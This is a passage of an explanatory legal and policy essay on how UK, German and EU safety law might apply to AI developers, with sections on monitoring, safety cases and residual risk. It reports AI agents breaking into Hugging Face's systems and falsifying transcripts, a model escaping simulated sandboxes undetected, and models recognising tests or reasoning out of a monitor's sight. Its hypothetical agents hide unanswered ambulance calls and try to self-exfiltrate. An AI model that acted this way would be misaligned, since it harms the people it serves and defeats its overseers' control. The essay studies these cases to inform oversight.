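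The training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true, so a fluent one could still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods, and a careful developer would have to do the same. Lindsey writes that such tools now support monitors that Anthropic uses in production, but are not reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

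Interpretability played no reported part in the investigation of the year's best-known incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. A law could at least require developers to preserve a model after a serious incident.

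### Monitoring

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical report that AISI published on 2 December, describes monitors that block an agent's harmful actions as a core approach to oversight. Another language model now commonly reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out a layered system in which probes look for warning signs in the model's internal activity, a second model reviews its behaviour, and further AI systems investigate before people respond.

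The best evidence that monitoring helps also comes from OpenAI. Henry quotes the company as saying that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The system was not running at the time. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it in hindsight and about its own product.

AISI's findings are less encouraging. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out its working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model's written reasoning reveals less when the model can do more without writing anything down.

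AISI also told models to break out of simulated computing environments while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of all runs, so about one run in six ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the result does not predict how often a released model would escape. It is still good evidence that monitoring has become harder.

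AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and have poorly understood limits.

### Staged release

A developer can release a model to a few people before releasing it to everyone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, with different safeguards for each. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and stops the work automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026). Staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

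OpenAI has been more cautious with GPT-6 Astra than with its earlier models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified it as the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The classification required stronger safeguards.

The benefit of staged release is hard to measure, because nobody knows what would have happened if a company had released the same model all at once. Staged release also does little about harm that occurs before release, such as the Hugging Face breach, in which the main model was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell.

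### Whether a whole industry can be behind

An AI company accused of doing too little will probably point out that its competitors do no more. The classic answer comes from an American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In 1928, a storm sank coal barges that two tugs were towing up the east coast. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. The tugs' owners argued that tug companies did not generally supply receivers.

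Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable. He accepted that prudent practice is usually common practice, but said that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts decide what care requires, and some precautions are so important that omitting them is inexcusable even if everyone else omits them too.

The argument depended on the receivers being cheap, reasonably reliable and easy to buy. Monitoring of internal AI agents comes fairly close to meeting those conditions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, which is expensive but evidently affordable. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company expanded the monitoring after the breach. A laboratory that let a dangerous agent work unmonitored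 in 2027 could hardly defend itself by showing that other laboratories did the same.

*The T.J. Hooper* gives less support to the argument that a laboratory should have used interpretability tools. A tug owner could buy a receiver and expect it to work, whereas a laboratory would have to build an interpretability tool for its own model, employ scarce specialists to interpret the results, and still not know how far to trust them. The July breach is a harder case, because OpenAI's statement is about the monitoring system it had later and does not prove that an equally good one was ready in time.

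### Employers who followed the code

English law gives employers more protection when they follow an official standard. *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), the case in which Lord Mance criticised "gross disproportion", concerned knitting workers whose hearing had suffered from years of factory noise. A 1972 government code set a limit of 90 decibels, and the noise at issue was between 85 and 90. The Supreme Court held by three votes to two that an ordinary employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, even though research had already shown that noise below the limit would damage some people's hearing. The majority also held that whether a workplace is "safe" depends on the knowledge and standards of the time.

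The trial judge had thought that two larger companies should have acted from the start of 1985, five years before ordinary employers, because they had understood the danger earlier than the rest of the industry. This follows the *Stokes* rule that an employer with greater knowledge may have to take greater care. The Supreme Court's judgment is firmer authority on the ordinary employers than on the better-informed ones.

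An AI developer would struggle to find a code that protected it in the same way. The knitting companies relied on a number the government had published. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI risk standards were written for narrow systems, before general-purpose models appeared. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer, but it sets no acceptable failure rate and expects providers to go beyond common practice when they test. A company's own safety framework deserves much less weight, because a company cannot create a defence by writing down what it already planned to do.

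The treatment of the two larger companies matters for laboratories with unpublished research. Suppose a laboratory discovers that its models often recognise a standard safety test without saying so, and keeps the finding secret. It can no longer rely on good results from that test, even if every competitor still does. The competitors can rely on the test until they learn of the problem or ought to have found it themselves. Publishing the finding would therefore raise the standard for the whole industry.

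A laboratory has a reason to publish what it knows, but it may prefer to hope that nobody finds out. An expert witness can establish what competent researchers knew only from what they published or what a court makes the laboratory disclose. Inspectors should therefore ask for internal test results before they ask what the rest of the industry does.

The knitting companies knew more than others about the danger, but anyone could buy ear protectors. A laboratory, by contrast, may discover a danger against which no protection exists. Its extra knowledge then bears on whether it should run or release the model at all.

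### What the companies' frameworks have in common

Company safety frameworks are the easiest evidence of common practice to collect. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared those of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025:

| Element | Companies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on release, and some form of accountability | 12 |
| Protection of the model against theft | 11 |
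| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out the model's full abilities | 7 |
| Misalignment or loss of control named among the dangers covered | 3 |

The last row includes Google DeepMind, which named misalignment, and Naver and xAI, which named loss of control. A few others covered related dangers, such as a model copying itself to other computers. An expert who relied only on the frameworks would conclude that companies generally protect their models from theft but don't generally promise to deal with misalignment.

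An inspector should look at what the companies do as well as what they have promised, because their promises alone would understate their work. Anthropic and OpenAI are not among the three, yet both do a great deal of alignment research. This may be because companies prefer to promise things they can measure. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed a public goal early by building an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against misuse. According to Cheng, Anthropic's published roadmap contained no goal for alignment.

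### Clauses about rivals

Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a rival's are weaker. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed this if another developer released a model with similarly dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It would also have to remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, so anyone relying on the clause would need to check whether it is still there.

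Anthropic's framework had a similar exception in 2025. The version that replaced it in February 2026 goes further and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

The companies' main reason is that restraint by one developer may achieve little. Anthropic argued that if careful developers pause alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has made a similar point about losing ground to competitors. The company says it nevertheless paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, which put it at some disadvantage to competitors. It wants all laboratories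 to accept common checks, the first being how well people can monitor a model, but has not proposed an exact threshold.

This reasoning is fairly strong for misuse. A terrorist needs only one model that will help, so a second unprotected model adds less danger than the first. The reasoning is much weaker for misalignment, because a rival's badly behaved agents do not make a company's own agents safer. If both companies stop monitoring, more agents go unmonitored than if only one does.

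A clause of this kind can also lower any legal standard based on what most companies do. Suppose four laboratories each review all the high-risk actions of their internal agents. One cuts its reviews to 40%. Two others use a clause like OpenAI's to cut theirs to 50%, which still leaves them more protective than the first. An expert will now find that most laboratories review half the actions or fewer, although the agents are as dangerous as before. If the first laboratory then cuts its reviews to 20%, the two with the clause can cut theirs again.

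The "reasonably practicable" test makes it harder for a laboratory to drop a safeguard than a standard based on common practice does. A laboratory that used to review every action its agents took has shown that it can do so. To justify stopping, it would have to prove that the cost had become grossly disproportionate to the risk. A rival's behaviour might reduce the benefit of a safeguard against misuse, but it would hardly affect the benefit of monitoring the laboratory's own agents.

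How a framework measures danger can have an effect similar to that of a rival clause. Under its framework, Meta assessed whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's release of an equally dangerous model could make Meta's look acceptable. OpenAI instead compared the help its model gives would-be makers of biological weapons with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that rivals' new releases cannot change.

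California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that uses an exception in its framework may still be complying. To avoid this, a drafter could specify that the required standard never falls merely because other developers have relaxed their safeguards. The provision should still let a company drop a measure that proves useless.

### Good practice and the forefront

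In HSE's strict sense, a method becomes good practice only once HSE has accepted it. The guidance on AI that HSE planned for 2026/27 would be an obvious place to start accepting methods. The table uses a looser test and counts a method as good practice if several leading organisations use it and an inspector could reasonably expect others to do so. Some of the entries are debatable.

| Measure | Good practice in December 2026 | The forefront |
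|---|---|---|
| Training | Training to a published specification | Checking that training has not taught the model to hide its misbehaviour |
| Testing | Tests for deception and overreach before release, some by outsiders, in a secure environment | Checking whether the model privately recognises the test |
| Interpretability | Nothing yet | Probes and text descriptions of internal activity, confirmed by other methods |
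| Monitoring | A second model that reviews agents' actions and reasoning, during internal use as well as after release | Several layers, including internal probes, tried out on past incidents and simulated attacks |
| Staged release | Strict control of internet access during research, then limited use before wide release | Automatic shutdown when a model leaves its permitted environment |

The entries on secure testing and internal monitoring draw heavily on the incidents of 2026. OpenAI and AISI both tightened internet access and expanded monitoring after their agents attacked real systems. Because these two organisations have different aims but adopted the same precautions, another organisation would need a good reason to omit them.

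Even a laboratory that did everything in the right-hand column could not show that its model had no dangerous tendencies left. Monitors miss some of what they are supposed to catch, and several layers may miss the same things if they all depend on what the model writes. Taylor and colleagues state that developers cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended.

The legal formulas also rest on the assumption, which the German judges made in *Kalkar*, that protection improves as knowledge does. But AISI found that some properties monitoring depends on are weakening faster than it had expected. A developer could therefore keep up with the state of the art every year and still have less control over its newest model than over the one before.

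## Proving that the duty was met

Even experts find it hard to say how much safer a particular alignment technique would have made a model. The outcome of a case about whether a developer did enough may therefore depend on which side has the burden of proof. In a British safety prosecution, that burden falls largely on the accused company, so a developer needs to be able to show what it considered, what it rejected and why.

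### The employer's burden

*Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* (1974) requires the accused to show that further precautions were not reasonably practicable. The same rule covers duties to do what is "practicable". When an MP asked the government to move the burden of proof to the prosecution, the minister refused, saying that defendants would already have considered what was practicable because the Act required them to (Hansard, 1975).

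In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords decided what the prosecution has to prove first. *Proving it in reverse* (Horlock and Snarr, 2009) recounts that Shaun Riley died in January 2003 while driving a dumper truck for Chargot Ltd. His employer, the main contractor and a director of both companies all appealed, arguing that the prosecution should have to identify the particular acts or omissions that broke the law.

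The Lords disagreed. Lord Hope, whom the Court of Appeal quoted in the steel gates case, said that the general duties "describe a result which the employer must achieve or prevent" and do not prescribe how. Once the prosecution proves that the employer exposed somebody to a material risk, the employer has to justify itself. Prosecutors must be more specific when nobody was hurt.

The employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more, but only on the balance of probabilities. By contrast, a person who pleads self-defence only has to raise some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove the defence. HSE's *Proving the offence* nevertheless advises prosecutors to present evidence of the measures the employer could have taken, because they may lose the chance to do so later and because the size of the employer's shortfall affects the sentence.

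A jury may therefore convict a company while still having a reasonable doubt about whether it could have done more. In *R v Davies* (2002), where a reversing digger had crushed a subcontractor at a plant hire firm, the Court of Appeal accepted this but upheld the rule. CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden* reports that the judges were thinking partly of cases involving complicated or state-of-the-art technology. In such cases, they said, the defendant may be "the only person who really knows when and what he has done".

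In *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021), a nursing home company challenged *Davies* in the Court of Appeal after a resident died from burns in a scalding bath. Its barrister argued that whether a precaution was practicable is an objective fact, not something only the defendant knows. The barrister added that HSE had ample powers to investigate, that both sides usually called experts, and that prosecutors proved dangerous driving without a reversed burden. The judges refused permission to appeal, mainly because the Lords had approved *Davies* in *Chargot*, so they did not have to answer each argument.

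The company's arguments are fairly strong in a case about a bathroom valve, since any competent heating engineer could tell a jury what was possible. They are weaker in a case about an advanced AI model that nobody outside the developer has examined closely.

Lord Hope's own reasoning applies less neatly to AI. In a passage quoted in *Don't mention rights* (2008), he contrasted people who may not know that they are carrying drugs with traders who can be expected to check where their goods come from. He thought employers were like the traders. An AI developer partly resembles both, because it cannot see everything its model has learned, but it chose to build the model and knows what precautions it took.

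### An accident nobody can explain

Section 40 applies only to prosecutions. Suppose an AI agent that handles emergency calls for an ambulance service marks a call as answered although no ambulance has gone, and the patient dies. Nobody can work out why the agent did it.

If the family sues for negligence, it has to name a precaution the developer should have taken and show that it would probably have saved the patient. The family's experts find only one such precaution, extra training that prevents about 40% of errors like this one. Even if the judge agrees that omitting it was careless, the family will probably lose, because the training would more likely than not have failed to prevent this error.

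In a prosecution, the same omission could be enough to convict. The prosecution does not have to prove that the training would have saved the patient, and the developer has to prove that the training was not reasonably practicable. This difference matters a lot for alignment because most available techniques make failures rarer without eliminating them.

A prosecution can also succeed when the cause of an accident is unknown. Solicitors Journal's *Sweet tangerine* describes a case with no witnesses and no known mechanism, in which the accident alone was enough to make the company defend its conduct. Judges in negligence cases occasionally draw a similar inference, for example that somebody was probably careless if a barrel falls out of a warehouse window. The inference is much weaker when an AI model misbehaves, since models sometimes do so even when their developers are careful.

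The family would also struggle to obtain evidence, since the developer holds the training records, the failed tests and the staff messages about them. The EU's new product liability presumptions are meant to ease this problem for injured people. Gaps in the evidence usually weaken the family's case in a British negligence claim, but they can weaken the developer's defence in a prosecution under the 1974 Act.

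### How a safety case works

Many industries organise their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and operators of offshore oil and gas installations must also prepare them.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into its scope, its objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe. A very short safety case for the ambulance agent might look like this:

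1. The claim is that, in this control room and with these tools, the agent will leave an unanswered call hidden in no more than 1 in 5,000 shifts.
2. The argument is that the agent rarely hides a call, and that a second model, the monitor, catches most of those it hides.
3. The evidence is a test of 200,000 simulated shifts. The agent hid a call in 200 of them and the monitor caught 180, leaving one undetected failure in 10,000 shifts.
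4. The main doubt is whether the agent behaved better because it recognised the simulation. If it hides calls three times as often in real use, the rate is about 1 in 3,300 and the claim is false.

Without the fourth step, the test result looks well within the limit. Once the doubt is written down, a reviewer can see what to check next, such as whether the agent does equally well on recordings of real calls.

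The method works less well for catastrophic risks. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues set the objective of keeping the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million. The evidence includes expert opinion, tests of the model's abilities and a report from outside testers. They do not present this evidence as sufficient, and none of it could directly measure so small a chance. The case depends almost entirely on the argument that the model is too weak to cause such harm, and that argument becomes harder to make as models improve.

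Safety cases also have critics in the industries that already use them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge complaints that safety cases give a false sense of assurance. They also find little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

### The York critique

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the name "safety case" but not most of the method. They mainly object that alignment safety cases tend to come at the end of development and argue that a model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published example in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on test evidence, with no argument connecting the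 two.

They want AI developers to adopt several established practices, beginning with a list of the ways the system could cause harm. Developers would try to eliminate each danger before settling for reducing it. They would keep a hazard log, a running list of dangers and the actions taken on each, and a named person would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The work would continue until the model was withdrawn.

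Their case study uses Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing a safety case as a tree of claims and evidence. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form. The case study's top claim is that an AI system will not lead to a catastrophe in a stated setting. The level below covers two dangers, help with weapons of mass destruction and deceptive alignment. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training and tests while hiding different aims.

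For deceptive alignment, the tree starts with a choice of two published definitions, followed by the claim that the developer has controlled the danger during development, at release and afterwards. The evidence includes training that makes the model's written reasoning more faithful, studies of its internal workings for signs that it recognises a test, and monitoring that catches unfaithful reasoning while the model is in use.

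The case study's results are all placeholders, such as an "X%" increase in faithfulness, with no minimum given for X. That is reasonable in an illustration, but a court would have to decide how large X must be. Much of the evidence also depends on the model's written reasoning. If that reasoning stops being informative, as AISI's findings suggest it might, several branches of the tree could fail together.

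The comparison with aircraft is only partly convincing as an account of what makes AI safe. Aircraft engineers know which design decisions prevent crashes, whereas an AI developer can make every decision carefully and still produce a misaligned model. But a duty of means applies to the developer's decisions, so the kind of record Feakins and colleagues recommend would be useful in court even if it could not prove the model was safe.

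Under section 40, the court asks whether the developer could reasonably have done more. A safety case only partly answers this question, because it is an argument that the system is safe enough. The developer therefore also needs a record of the measures it rejected.

### A record of measures considered and rejected

The entries below continue the ambulance agent example with hypothetical figures. They again use a value of £2 million per prevented death and a disproportion factor of 10.

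| Date | What the developer knew | Measure considered | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | The agent hides a call in 1 in 1,000 simulated shifts | A monitor that checks every closed call | Adopted. It caught 90% of hidden calls |
| 4 March | The monitor misses 10% | Staff who check every closed call | Rejected. It would cost £3 million a year to prevent one death in ten years, 15 times the benefit |
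| 18 March | Outside evaluators found that the monitor misses 16% | The same staff checks | Adopted. The cost is now about 9 times the benefit |
| 2 April | A new paper reports that similar agents behave better in simulations | Tests on recordings of real calls | Adopted. Release delayed by two weeks |
| 9 April | The agent still sometimes hides calls | Training a new agent from the beginning | Rejected. It would cost £30 million, with no evidence that it would help |

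The independent review on 18 March changed the decision about staff checks. The developer's figure for the monitor was only slightly too optimistic, but correcting it raised the expected benefit of the checks by 60% and brought their cost below the limit. Without the first entry about staff checks, nobody would have known to revisit that decision.

The reason in the last entry is weak. The developer carries the burden of proof, so it cannot rely on a lack of evidence that retraining would work, particularly if it never looked for any. It could instead run a small trial, or show that the staff checks already catch nearly all the errors that retraining might prevent.

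Dates matter because the law expects a company to act on new findings without undue delay. If the developer had read the paper on 2 April and released the agent the next day without further tests, the entry would be damaging. A developer that keeps no record in order to avoid such entries takes a risk under section 40, because it will find it hard to prove that it considered anything.

The developer should also record its reasons for any departure from official guidance. If HSE approved a code of practice for AI under the 1974 Act, failure to follow a relevant provision would count as a breach unless the developer showed it had complied in another way.

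### What Measure 10.1 adds

Measure 10.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign the Code of Practice to keep detailed descriptions of their model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after release. They must also keep track of their key decisions and their reasons for choosing the methods they rely on to comply.

This is close to what a British developer would need, but it focuses on the methods the company chose. A company could give excellent reasons for using one monitoring system without mentioning a better one that it rejected. The rejection might count as a "key decision", but the measure doesn't make this clear. The ten-year period appears in the paragraph about technical descriptions, so it may not cover the reasons.

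The AI Office can now demand the company's reasons, but the company may keep them in different places and compile them when asked. This saves paperwork but makes it easier to supply a reason after the decision. One of the Code's recitals warns that information about a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of it. For the same reason, a company would be wise to record why it rejected a safeguard when it makes that decision.

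Other parts of the Code help fill the gap. A company's report to the AI Office must describe the limitations of its safeguards and include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder to show officials only the best results. The Code also recommends that the executive who monitors risk management not be responsible for research or products.

### How the record can mislead

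Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm what a company already intended to do. Feakins and colleagues worry that alignment safety cases could become paper safety too. An inspector can look for decisions that changed because of the assessment, such as the staff checks for the ambulance agent. If a developer has assessed ten models and never delayed a release, added a safeguard or dropped a feature as a result, either none of the models needed changes, which is very unlikely, or the developer did not take the assessments seriously.

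A company that has already announced a release date may write its safety case to justify that date. Reviewers can detect this mostly from the order of events. Staff may have raised a limit a few days after a model exceeded it, repeated a failed test until the model passed, or resolved every doubt in the final week. Some AI researchers have suggested that reviewers should also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Even so, having a second team argue against release seems a sensible precaution when the first team works for the company waiting to sell the product.

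Hindsight can also mislead a court in the opposite direction. After the patient's death, a check on that type of call looks obvious, but in March it may have been one of fifty equally plausible ideas. A fair expert would say which of the other forty-nine the developer should also have adopted and what they would all have cost together, and should rely only on research available at the time. Foreseeability is relevant to what was reasonably practicable, so a dated record can protect a careful developer.

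When companies explain why they rejected a safety measure, cost is the reason they are most tempted to leave out. An AI developer with a duty to do whatever is "technically feasible" might keep its cost reasoning in a separate document, as consultants advised some medical device manufacturers to do. It would call a measure unsuitable in its safety file but too expensive in an email to the finance department. Inspectors should therefore ask for budgets and release plans as well as the safety file. Under the "reasonably practicable" test, a developer has little reason to conceal the cost of a measure, because it must reveal that cost to prove it was grossly disproportionate.

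## What follows when no available measure is enough

A developer may be able to prove that it considered every known safety measure and adopted all the useful ones, yet still have a dangerous model. It then needs to know whether it may go ahead.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to run long research projects in automated laboratories. The developer has used every published alignment method and several of its own. In sealed tests, the model still tries to copy itself to an outside computer in 3 out of 1,000 projects, and a monitor stops nine in ten of these attempts. Nobody knows why the model does this or how to train it to stop. Experts disagree about whether an escaped copy would be a nuisance or a catastrophe.

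Existing law offers three answers. An English mining case suggests that the developer has done its duty and that other people must live with the remaining risk. Under German nuclear law, the developer would have to wait until somebody found a better method. European machinery law would let the developer proceed if it came as close to safety as it could.

### The roof of the gypsum mine

In *Marshall v Gotham Co Ltd* (1954), a miner died when part of a gypsum mine's roof fell. The cause was slickenside, a smooth natural surface in the rock along which a block can slip without warning. It was very rare, and no known test would have revealed it. The mine's owner had to keep the roof secure so far as was reasonably practicable, and the House of Lords held that the owner was not liable.

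The hidden flaw was only part of the reason, because the owner could have propped up the roof without knowing where it would fall. Lord Reid thought judges should be slow to call a workable precaution unreasonable when lives are at stake. But the danger was very rare, and the props would have cost a good deal without giving anything like complete protection. They might also have made the miners feel safer than they were.

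The laboratory developer could cite *Marshall* if it had rejected an expensive monitor that caught few escapes. The case helps the developer less with the risk as a whole, because the mine owner had no reason to suspect that piece of roof, whereas the developer has watched its model try to escape. If tests had shown that 3 in every 1,000 metres of roof were about to fall, but not which 3, a court would surely have expected the owner to prop up all of it or keep the miners out.

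The usual argument for tolerating the remaining risk is that the law should not demand the impossible. The developer can leave the model switched off, so the argument is a good reason not to punish the developer for failing to fix the model but gives little reason to allow its use. The argument would also give the lightest duties to the industries that understand their dangers least, because they have the fewest known precautions.

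British law allows an inspector to stop a company's activity even if the company has done everything reasonably practicable. Under section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, an inspector who believes that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice without showing that the company has broken the law. The company must then stop the activity until it has dealt with the risk, although it can appeal to a tribunal. The laboratory developer could therefore have a complete defence to a prosecution and still have to switch the model off, if an inspector knew about the escape attempts and was confident enough to act.

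### The licence that must be refused

In its Kalkar ruling, the German Constitutional Court held that the authority must refuse a licence if engineers cannot yet build the precautions that are necessary according to the latest science. The court concluded that current technical feasibility does not limit the precaution required. Gerhard Roller quotes the passage in a 2002 legal opinion published by GRS, a German organisation for reactor safety research.

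Under this rule, if no one could fix the model's behaviour, that would be a reason to refuse the developer a licence. Proving that no competitor could do better would not help the developer.

The judges also held that demanding absolute certainty would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost every official approval of technology. They concluded that people have to rely on "practical reason", and that uncertainty beyond that threshold is inescapable and must be borne by all citizens. *Deutschland darf Kernenergie nicht willkürlich verbieten* (2018), a leaflet from the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia, reproduces this passage.

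A developer who quoted only the court's passage about uncertainty would leave out its demanding threshold, which is that the state of science and technology must make the harm appear practically impossible. In a statement to the German parliament, Raetzke says that society has to bear the remaining risk as long as the Atomic Energy Act requires that very high level of precaution. By the same reasoning, a developer subject to a much weaker duty could not expect the public to bear whatever risk was left.

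The laboratory model has tried to escape in tests, so nobody could call its escape practically impossible. A harder case is a model that passes every test but might be hiding its aims. Germany's Federal Administrative Court faced a comparable problem in 1985, when it ruled on a planned nuclear plant at Wyhl. Until then, most authorities had treated precaution much like ordinary police work, in which officials act once a danger is reasonably likely. According to Roller's opinion for GRS, the court held that this was not enough. Officials must also consider possible harm when the only reason they cannot rule it out is that science can neither confirm nor refute a causal link. They must take account of "merely theoretical" reasoning and calculations as well as engineers' experience.

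A theory of how training might produce a deceptive model could therefore count against a licence before any such model had caused an accident. The authority need not accept every isolated scientific opinion, but the large international assessments share the concern about deceptive AI. If German officials applied the Wyhl standard to AI, developers might struggle to get a licence for the most capable models.

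German courts found the threshold hard to apply even to reactors. In the Wyhl case, an administrative court in Freiburg decided that the plant needed a structure to contain the reactor's pressure vessel if it burst. A higher court in Mannheim heard expert evidence and concluded that a catastrophic burst was practically impossible. The threshold would probably be harder to apply to AI, because researchers know far less about why models deceive than engineers know about why steel vessels fail.

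Roller describes how German scholars also disagreed in the late 1970s about which risks could remain. Rüdiger Breuer thought that below a certain probability, officials should require further precautions only if those precautions were technically feasible and proportionate. Bernd Bender thought officials could tolerate only risks that nobody had been able to identify. In his view, once scientists knew how an event could lead to a disaster, the operator had to prevent it, however unlikely it was.

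Bender's view would be very strict on the laboratory developer, which has itself identified the problem. It would also give developers a reason not to look for problems, unless the authority ran its own tests. Breuer's view avoids that incentive but requires an estimate of the probability of a disaster, which nobody can yet make reliably for advanced AI.

Marburger (1981), in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, argued that the limit could not depend on knowledge alone. If it did, the operator's duty would never end, because anything scientists cannot rule out is possible and engineers can nearly always make a plant safer if cost does not matter. He wanted practical reason to include a comparison of effort and benefit, at least in the grey area between an obvious danger and an acceptable risk. He considered it a value judgement whether danger begins at a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000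 or 1 in 10 million.

Marburger's approach is more lenient than the court's wording, but it might not help the laboratory developer. He accepted that cost is irrelevant where the danger is clear. He also concluded from the state's constitutional duty to protect life that the state must not permit new technologies until people can sufficiently control their risks. It is hard to describe a model as sufficiently controlled if it repeatedly tries to escape and nobody understands why.

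### As close as possible

The safety requirements in Annex III of the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation are mandatory, but the state of the art may not allow a manufacturer to meet their objectives. In that case, the manufacturer must design the machine to come as close to those objectives as possible. A 2006 directive contained the same principle.

One of the requirements is that a machine whose control system learns must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and that people must be able to correct it at any time. A manufacturer that cannot predict every movement of a learning robot arm can still slow the arm down, put a fence around it and warn workers about the danger that remains.

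The manufacturer's duty continues even when the manufacturer cannot reach the objective. Under a similar rule, the laboratory developer would have to cut the model's network access, add a second monitor and tell customers how often the model tries to escape, although none of these measures would stop it from trying. The developer could then sell the model. The principle does not specify how close to the objective a product must come.

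For most machines that omission is tolerable. A factory with ten robots is safer if nine stay inside their fences than if five do. Partial success is less useful when a single failure could be catastrophic. If the developer runs 10,000 projects a month, it can expect 30 escape attempts, of which the monitor misses 3, so the first undetected escape would come after about ten days on average. A monitor ten times better would delay it to a little over three months. The extra time is useful if researchers are close to a cure, but otherwise the improvement mostly postpones the escape.

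### Two readings of the AI Act

Legal commentary on the EU AI Act contains both the tolerant answer and the strict one, sometimes in the same article. One analysis of the final Act, which relies on ALARP, considers an AI system that balances the load on an electricity grid. A very rare condition could still cause an outage that nobody knows how to prevent. The analysis suggests the provider might argue that the risk is acceptable until new solutions emerge, because the provider has reduced it as far as current technology allows. But it also concludes that a company should not deploy a high-risk system if even state-of-the-art measures cannot make the risk acceptable.

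The two statements are compatible if the size of the risk decides which one applies. HSE's tolerability limits work this way, because effort alone cannot make a risk above the limit acceptable. The risk of an occasional power cut could fall below such a limit, while the risk from an AI system that might take control of the grid would probably be above it.

The statements conflict if a risk becomes acceptable because no solution exists. Every provider that had used the state of the art would then have an acceptable risk by definition, and no system would be too dangerous to deploy. Article 9(5) also counts against this reading, because its separate requirement that the remaining risk be acceptable would be pointless if technically feasible reductions always satisfied it.

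The stricter reading therefore seems right for high-risk systems, but it needs a risk limit, which the Act does not supply. Providers usually assess their own compliance, so a provider can set the limit just above the risk its system already poses. Article 82 offers some protection. If a national authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require the company to remove the danger. If nobody knows how to do that, the company may have to withdraw the system.

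Article 82 does not cover general-purpose models as such. For the most capable of these, Measure 4.2 of the Code of Practice comes close to the Kalkar rule, since it forbids a signatory to proceed if it has found the risk unacceptable. The main difference is that the signatory makes that judgment itself, whereas a German nuclear operator needed a licence from the authorities.

### Whether stopping counts as a measure

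If the measures a developer must consider include not releasing the model, some available measure is always enough, and any duty to reduce risk could become a ban on release.

A literal test of technical feasibility would require companies to withhold high-risk systems, since a company can always decide not to release one. But the EU legislature plainly expected companies to sell such systems. A court would therefore probably read Article 9(5) as covering changes to a system's design, and decide whether the system can be released under the separate requirement that the remaining risk be acceptable.

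Under the "reasonably practicable" test, a judge could weigh the cost of stopping against the risk. But if two models were equally dangerous, the more profitable one would then be harder to stop.

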